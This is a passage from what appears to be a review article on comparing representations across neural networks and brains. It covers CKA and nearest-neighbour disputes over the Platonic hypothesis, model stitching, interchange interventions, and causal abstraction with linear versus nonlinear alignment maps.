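| Gröger and colleagues | CKA, Procrustes and neighbours in 204 model pairs | Chance similarity and the search over layers | The rise in neighbour overlap isn't due to chance; the evidence for a rise in global similarity is weak |
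| Koepke and colleagues | Neighbours among up to 15 million samples; CKA and RSA on ImageNet | Sample size, caption length and same-modality agreement | Vision and language models agree far less about fine neighbourhoods than models of one modality do |
| You and colleagues | Neighbours and spanning trees, with and without distances | Chance, the search over layers and which links are compared | The rise is clearer for which inputs are linked than for how far apart they are |
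| Shi and colleagues | Neighbours, spanning trees and CKA | Neighbourhood scale, layer, data preparation and calibration | Different tests explain much of the conflict; growth in global similarity is undecided |

Some of these disagreements are about facts. More data could show whether CKA between vision and language models rises with size when the layers and data preparation are held fixed, and whether larger models share more of the bridges in their spanning trees. Testing new vision models alongside new language models would show whether alignment has really levelled off.

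Other disagreements concern what convergence should mean. Koepke and colleagues and Shi and colleagues agree that overlap at $k=10$ falls as the sample grows but stays roughly stable when $k$ grows in proportion. They disagree about what this implies, and further measurements of overlap would not settle the question. Koepke and colleagues hold that models that represent the world in the same way should agree at every level of detail, so they count the fall as evidence against convergence. Shi and colleagues treat the two sample sizes as different tests, and a pair of models can pass one and fail the other.

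It is also unclear how much agreement the Platonic hypothesis requires when two kinds of data contain different information. Huh and colleagues acknowledged that touch can convey an object's shape but not its colour, and that such differences may prevent models from becoming identical. If the hypothesis covers only the information that both kinds of data contain, it isn't refuted by disagreement about a detail found in only one, such as the exact angle of a car. But it then needs an independent account of what information the two share, or any disagreement could be excused as missing information.

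*The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) raises a separate problem for the claim about reality. It accepts that representations from different modalities have similar structure but rejects the Platonic account of this similarity, which treats the world as a set of events with certain probabilities. Events aren't representations, so a model's representations couldn't converge to them.

*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) objects that measures based on how activity varies together can't settle what a representation is about. Philosophers call this the disjunction problem. Suppose a unit responds to horses and also to cows in poor light. It might represent horses and sometimes make mistakes, or it might correctly represent "horse or dimly lit cow". Both descriptions fit its activity equally well, so if a vision model and a language model both have such a unit, their similarity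 score will be the same under either.

*The Concept of Representation in ML* takes Gröger and colleagues' results as a sign that this problem has practical consequences. But calibration deals with chance similarity, and even a perfectly calibrated score would leave the meaning of the shared unit just as uncertain. The paper also suggests, more promisingly, that a stronger version of the hypothesis would require examining how a system uses its representations in a task.

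## Testing whether the shared feature does the same work

A model and a target can both separate animals from vehicles even if only one of them uses the distinction to produce its output. This can happen even after an analyst has ruled out chance, the inputs and obvious covariates as explanations for the match. The simplest case is a model unit whose outgoing weights are all zero. Its activity may match a neuron in the target perfectly and raise the similarity score, but deleting it would not change the model's output.

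Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, give three conditions for saying that an internal state represents a property in a task. The state must carry information about the property, the system must use that information to perform the task, and it must be possible for the state to misrepresent the property. A similarity score provides evidence for the first condition at most.

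### The same output from different representations

A two-layer linear network multiplies its input $x$ by a matrix $W_1$ to get the hidden activations, then multiplies those by $W_2$ to get the output. Inserting an invertible matrix and its inverse between the two layers therefore changes the hidden activations but none of the outputs.

Suppose two networks each receive two numbers, one for category (1 for an animal, −1 for a vehicle) and one for setting (1 for indoors, −1 for outdoors), and have to copy both to their output. Network 1 divides the setting by ten in its hidden layer and multiplies it by ten afterwards. Network 2 does the same with the category.

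| Photograph | Hidden layer, network 1 | Hidden layer, network 2 | Output of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animal indoors | (1, 0.1) | (0.1, 1) | (1, 1) |
| Animal outdoors | (1, −0.1) | (0.1, −1) | (1, −1) |
| Vehicle indoors | (−1, 0.1) | (−0.1, 1) | (−1, 1) |
| Vehicle outdoors | (−1, −0.1) | (−0.1, −1) | (−1, −1) |

The networks compute the same function, but linear CKA between their hidden layers is only 0.02, and mKNN with $k=1$ is zero. Conversely, if two networks have the same first layer, every similarity measure gives their hidden layers a perfect score, even when one network outputs only the category and the other only the setting.

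Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, worked out every pair of weight matrices that solves a given task as well as a two-layer linear network can. Most of these solutions put few limits on the hidden layer. For one task, placing items in a hierarchy, they found a perfect solution in which the items' hidden activations formed the outline of an elephant. They call such representations task-agnostic, because the table of similarities between inputs depends on which solution the network has.

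Other solutions are task-specific, meaning the training data fully determine the similarity table. This happens if the network's weights are as small as the task allows, or if its hidden activations and output weights are. The hidden layer can then vary only by rotation or reflection, which doesn't change the table.

Braun and colleagues tested how similarity scores changed as they moved networks at random among solutions to the same task. RSA scores between task-agnostic networks fluctuated unpredictably, whether or not the two networks computed the same function. Scores between task-specific networks stayed constant, although the two kinds of small-norm solution didn't match each other perfectly even for the same function. Linear predictivity depended more on the type of solution than on whether the networks computed the same function. Task-agnostic networks predicted others well because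 their hidden layers also retained input directions that the task didn't need.

Why would a network have a task-specific representation at all? Better performance on new data doesn't require one, and neither does resistance to noise in the inputs, which depends only on the product $W_1W_2$. Noise in the weights is different. With suitably scaled noise, it adds an error that is proportional, apart from a constant, to

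$$\lVert XW_1\rVert_F^2+\lVert W_2\rVert_F^2 .$$

For either network in the table, this sum is about 105, because multiplying a weak signal by ten also multiplies the errors in it. The sum can be as low as 8, but only if category and setting are equally strong. All solutions with that value place the four photographs at the corners of a square, so their similarity tables are identical. If training or evolution favours robust weights, systems with similar functions should have similar representations, but the analyst needs a reason to think it does favour them in the systems being compared.

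Braun and colleagues' proofs cover only two-layer linear networks, but they also trained a ReLU network on handwritten digits, then adjusted it until its hidden activations for 1,024 training images together resembled a picture of two elephants. Its predicted labels for the whole training set stayed the same. Such a network is unlikely to arise by ordinary training, and their starting network, trained from small initial weights, had a task-specific representation. Yamins and Nayebi's theorems, which limit how far two good solutions can differ, exclude linear networks and units that have no effect on the next layer. The two analyses are therefore compatible, but the researchers differ in which networks they treat as typical.

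### What a linear readout could recover

Many researchers study a representation's function by training a linear decoder to recover a property of the input from the activations. *What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information* (Harvey, Lipshutz and Williams, 2024) showed that several similarity measures can be interpreted in terms of such decoders.

Let $z$ be a list of $n$ target values, one per input, such as 1 for each animal and −1 for each vehicle. The best decoder for the representation $X$ is the set of weights $w$ that maximises

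$$\tfrac1n z^{\top}Xw-\tfrac12 w^{\top}Gw .$$

The first part is larger when the decoded values agree more with the target values, and the matrix $G$ determines what the decoder has to keep small. The decoded values are $K_Xz$, with $K_X=\tfrac1n XG^{-1}X^{\top}$. A decoder for $Y$ gives $K_Yz$, and the agreement between the two is $z^{\top}K_XK_Yz$. If the targets are random, with uncorrelated values of equal variance for the different inputs, the average agreement is the trace of $K_XK_Y$.

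If $G$ is the identity matrix, which penalises large weights, rescaling this average to lie between 0 and 1 gives exactly linear CKA. If $G$ is the covariance of the activations, which penalises strong decoder output however small the weights, the result is the average squared canonical correlation. This difference explains why the measures disagree in the photograph example. With CKA's penalty, the decoded setting is 100 times weaker than the decoded category in network 1, and the reverse holds in network 2. CCA does not penalise large weights, so both properties can be decoded equally well from both networks and the score is 1.

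Procrustes distance is stricter. Harvey and colleagues prove that a small Procrustes distance between suitably normalised representations guarantees a small average distance between decoded values. But the average distance between decoded values can be small even when the Procrustes distance is not, if the representations differ along many dimensions. This agrees with what Cloos and colleagues found when they optimised Procrustes and CKA scores together.

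A high CKA therefore has a functional meaning, but only as an average over arbitrary targets. There are $2^{1000}$ ways to label 1,000 photographs as 1 or −1, and the average gives no special weight to the split into animals and vehicles. Harvey and colleagues suggest fixing $z$ when the analyst has a particular hypothesis. In the photograph example, the categories decoded from the two networks are perfectly correlated and differ only in strength. That result is more useful for a claim about categories than a CKA of 0.02.

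Even then, the analyst's decoder is not part of the network, so it can recover a property from a unit with no outgoing weights as easily as from one that drives the output.

### Stitching one network to another

Model stitching uses the late layers of one network (the receiver) to decode the output of the early layers of another (the sender). An analyst freezes both sets of layers and trains a small connecting layer between them. Lenc and Vedaldi introduced the method in 2015, and *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations* (Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak, 2021) developed it into a general way of comparing networks.

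If $f$ is the early part of the sender, $g$ is the late part of the receiver and $\mathcal L$ is the error on the task, the stitching penalty is

$$\min_{s\in\mathcal S}\mathcal L(g\circ s\circ f)-\mathcal L(\text{receiver}),$$

where $\mathcal S$ is the set of connecting layers that the analyst allows. A penalty of 3 percentage points means that replacing the receiver's early layers with the sender's makes the receiver wrong on 3% more of the test images. This is easier to interpret than the difference between CKA scores of 0.9 and 0.8.

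The connecting layer has to be simple, or it could learn the task by itself. For convolutional networks, Bansal and colleagues used a layer that mixes channels in the same way at every position in the image. It can undo an invertible change like the one in the photograph example just by multiplying one unit by 0.1 and the other by 10. As a control, they used an untrained network as the sender. The penalty was high, especially at later layers, so the connecting layer wasn't learning the whole task by itself.

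Networks trained on CIFAR-10 from different random weights had stitching penalties of at most about 3%, at every layer and for several architectures. On ImageNet, the early layers of networks trained without labels could replace those of a network trained with labels, with a penalty of up to 5%. In a similar comparison on CIFAR-10, CKA ranged from 0.35 to 0.9 depending on the layer, while the stitching penalty never exceeded 3%.

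Such differences arise partly because stitching ignores activity that the receiver doesn't need. Suppose a layer has 512 uncorrelated units of equal variance, and we add 1,000 units of random noise with the same variance. With plenty of inputs, CKA between the original and enlarged layers is $\sqrt{512/1512}$, or about 0.58. The stitching penalty would be close to zero, because the connecting layer can discard the noise.

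The result of stitching also depends on which network supplies the early layers. When Bansal and colleagues connected early layers from a network trained on 25,000 images to the later layers of one trained on 10,000, the second network improved. Early layers from a wider network also improved a narrower one, but early layers from the narrower network did not improve the wider one. A symmetric measure such as CKA could show only that the two representations differed.

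### When stitching succeeds without shared information

A low penalty means that the receiver can use what the sender provides, but later experiments showed that the two can still represent different information.

Hernandez, Dangovski and colleagues (2023), in *Model Stitching*, connected layers at different depths. In small convolutional networks, accuracy stayed high when the sender's layer was much deeper than the receiver's, although layers so far apart should represent different things. They suggested that the connecting layer finds activations that differ from the receiver's usual ones but lead to similar results.

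In *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025) successfully stitched together classifiers with very different biases, and networks trained on different tasks with different kinds of data. They even stitched clustered random noise into networks trained on handwritten digits or ImageNet.

The noise result makes sense if the sender's random activations form ten well-separated clusters, one for each digit. The connecting layer then only has to move each cluster to a point that the receiver's late layers classify as the right digit. The stitched network is accurate even though the sender contains no information about strokes or loops. Similarly, a network that recognises cows by their shape and one that recognises them by the grass around them could be stitched together and pass the test, as long as the test photographs show cows on grass.

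Bansal's control doesn't rule this out, because the untrained network it uses has no class clusters. For a late layer, noise clustered by class is a better control. If stitching from the noise gives as low a penalty as stitching from the trained sender, the result shows only that the sender separates the classes. Early layers usually don't separate classes so cleanly, so low penalties there are harder to explain this way.

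The analyst can also change the connecting layer's training objective. *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (2025) argues that training the layer to produce the right final output is too lenient, because the layer can exploit irregularities in how the receiver makes decisions, while training it to reproduce the receiver's activations is too strict, because this penalises differences that the later layers ignore. As a compromise, the paper proposes training the stitched network to match the receiver's activations from the connecting layer up to the last hidden layer. The clusters of noise would then have to produce the right intermediate activations as well as the right digit. The paper attributes Smith's results to ordinary stitching's failure to account for which changes to an input each network ignores. In the example of the cows, replacing the grass with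 sand would reveal the difference.

### Changing the feature in both systems

Stitching replaces a whole layer, while a claim of resemblance often concerns one feature. To test whether both systems use that feature, the analyst can change it in each of them and compare what happens. For the distinction between animals and vehicles, the procedure could be:

1. In each system, find the direction in activation space that separates animals from vehicles.
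2. Run each system on a photograph of an animal, but replace the activity along that direction with its value for a photograph of a vehicle. Leave the other activity in that layer unchanged and let the later layers run as usual.
3. Record how the output changes, including parts of it that the feature shouldn't affect.
4. Repeat the test with a random direction, changed by the same amount.
5. Compare the effects in the two systems over many pairs of photographs.

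Step 2 is an interchange intervention. It uses values the system produces for real inputs, so it is less likely to push the activity into a state that never normally occurs.

Suppose the change switches the model's answer from animal to vehicle in 85% of cases and the target's in only 4%, while changes in random directions switch each system's answer in 3% of cases. Both systems contain the feature, but only the model clearly relies on it at that layer. The target may rely on another copy of the same information elsewhere, so the analyst should try other layers and groups of units before concluding that the target doesn't use the feature.

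This kind of test is much easier with networks than with brains. As Geiger and colleagues point out, the only limit on experiments with an artificial network is the amount of computation available. Nobody can yet set an arbitrary pattern of activity across a human brain region. When comparing a model with a brain, the analyst can often show that the model uses the shared feature but has only correlational evidence that the brain uses it too.

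### Mapping a network onto an algorithm

Two systems might both depend on a feature but use it differently. Causal abstraction addresses this by comparing a network with a simpler algorithm that has named variables. If two networks implement the same algorithm, their matching variables play the same role in it.

A standard example is the hierarchical equality task. The input is two pairs of objects, and the answer is "yes" if both pairs match or neither does. One algorithm checks whether the left pair matches, then whether the right pair matches, and finally whether the two results agree.

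| | Left pair matches | Right pair matches | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| First input | yes | no | no |
| Second input | no | no | yes |
| First input, with the left result from the second | no | no | yes |

If a network implements this algorithm, some part of its activity should correspond to the left result. Copying that activity from the run on the second input into the run on the first should change the network's answer from "no" to "yes". Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such swaps after which the network gives the same answer as the algorithm.

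Formally, let $\tau$ translate the network's states into the algorithm's, and let $\omega$ translate interventions. The algorithm is an abstraction of the network if

$$\tau\big(\text{network after intervention } i\big)=\text{algorithm after intervention } \omega(i)$$

for every intervention $i$ under consideration. In other words, intervening on the network and then translating gives the same result as translating first and then intervening on the algorithm.

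In the strictest version, each variable corresponds to its own set of units, but trained networks are rarely laid out this way. Geiger and colleagues describe earlier work in which a network trained on the equality task matched the algorithm only after the researchers rotated the activations in a hidden layer. The usual method, distributed alignment search, therefore learns a reversible transformation of the activations, called an alignment map, and swaps parts of the transformed activations.

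*When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that agreement under interventions doesn't by itself show where in the network each variable is represented. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026), which uses causal abstraction to compare circuits across networks, notes that the same network and algorithm can have more than one alignment map.

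### Any network and any algorithm

Most studies allow only linear alignment maps, but the definition of causal abstraction doesn't require this. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that without such a limit, almost any network matches almost any algorithm for its task. The proof has five assumptions:

- The possible inputs can be listed, as strings of text can.
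- Different inputs always produce different activations in every layer.
- In every layer, some pattern of activations leads to each possible output.
- The network is large enough, and has enough layers in the right order, to fit the algorithm's variables.
- The network solves the task.

The argument is roughly that, because no two inputs produce the same activations, a sufficiently complicated map can identify the input from its activations and compute the algorithm's variables from it. After a swap, the map can produce activations that make the later layers give whatever answer the algorithm requires. The network therefore doesn't need to contain the algorithm, because the map does. This is much like Watanabe's problem, where allowing every possible property made all pairs equally similar.

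Sutter and colleagues then tested whether such maps can be learned in practice. On the equality task, linear maps worked less well in the third layer of a small network than in earlier layers, which would normally suggest that the variables were no longer in usable form. With nonlinear maps, accuracy was close to perfect in every layer, and it exceeded 80% even in a network with random weights.

They also tested Pythia language models on sentences in which one of two named people gives something to the other, and the model has to complete the sentence with the recipient's name. The algorithm had one variable, for the order of the names. Only the two larger models, with 160 million and 410 million parameters, learned the task. Yet nonlinear maps matched the algorithm perfectly to randomly initialised models of every size, including the sizes that failed to learn the task even after full training.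 So although the theorem assumes that the network solves the task, a match doesn't require this in practice.

The theorem shows only that a suitable map exists, and Sutter and colleagues describe the map in their proof as a form of extreme overfitting. Their learned maps did work on held-out examples of the usual kind, but test accuracy was low when the training and test sentences used different names. One algorithm for the equality task, which copied the first object, stayed near 50% with every type of map, probably because the nonlinear map wasn't powerful enough. Some false matches are hard to find, but enough are easy to find that a high score from an unrestricted map is very weak evidence.

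### What justifies a limit on the mapping

The obvious reply is to limit the map, usually to linear transformations. Sutter's own results give this some support. In the largest Pythia model, a powerful nonlinear map scored almost perfectly throughout training, even before the model could do the task. The linear map's score rose roughly in step with the model's performance and became nearly perfect only at the end. Any useful test should distinguish a trained network from an untrained one, and the linear map did so in this case.

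Besides the more plausible results they give, one argument for linear maps is that the next layer starts with a linear step, so it can easily use whatever a linear map can extract. This makes linearity a reasonable default but not a rule, because later layers can also use information that is stored nonlinearly. Geiger and colleagues cite small recurrent networks that stored sequences of symbols in a nonlinear form. A linear map would miss a variable stored this way, and the analyst might wrongly conclude that two networks didn't share it.

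Linear maps can also find variables that aren't there. *Parasite Features* (2026) shows that some linear maps link causally unrelated features in a way that imitates the proposed variable. With a more flexible map, the paper found a pathway through which the gender of a sentence's subject appeared to control whether the verb was singular or plural. Swapping activity along such a pathway changes the output as predicted, although the network doesn't normally compute the answer that way. Sutter and colleagues likewise found that linear maps sometimes scored higher than the network's own accuracy, which suggests the maps had learned part of the task.

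Geiger and colleagues offer a different justification. They accept that a network matched by a complicated map implements the algorithm in a minimal sense, because we can use the map to control the network. But they deny that every such match explains the network's behaviour. They consider a circuit for the equality task that computes whether the left pair matches and what the final answer is, but doesn't separately compute whether the right pair matches. A reversible translation recovers the missing variable, since the left result and the answer together determine it. However, to change only the left result, the analyst also has to rewrite how the circuit computes the answer.

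Geiger and colleagues think a good explanation should predict what the system will do in new situations. Suppose a child solves the equality task with a pair of shapes and a pair of faces. If the child really compares the results for the two pairs, the child should also be able to solve it with a pair of arrows, provided they can tell up from down. If a map depends on the details of particular inputs, we have no reason to expect this. Geiger and colleagues cite work by Huang and colleagues in which variables found with linear maps helped predict how language models would behave on variants of a task.

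The analyst can test the limit by fitting the map on one set of inputs, then measuring interchange intervention accuracy on inputs that differ in ways the claim treats as irrelevant, such as new names or objects. Running the same search on a random network shows how much accuracy can come from the map alone. If the claim is about two networks, the variable should pass these tests in both, and the same change to it should have the same effect on their outputs.

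The choice of new inputs still depends on the claim. If two language models are claimed to share a variable for the order of any two names, a map's failure on unfamiliar names counts against that claim. The same failure would count less against a claim about a fixed list of names. Geiger and colleagues expect that the appropriate limit on the map may differ between brains and artificial networks and between tasks. A linear map that generalises well for one pair of systems therefore doesn't justify using only linear maps for another pair.
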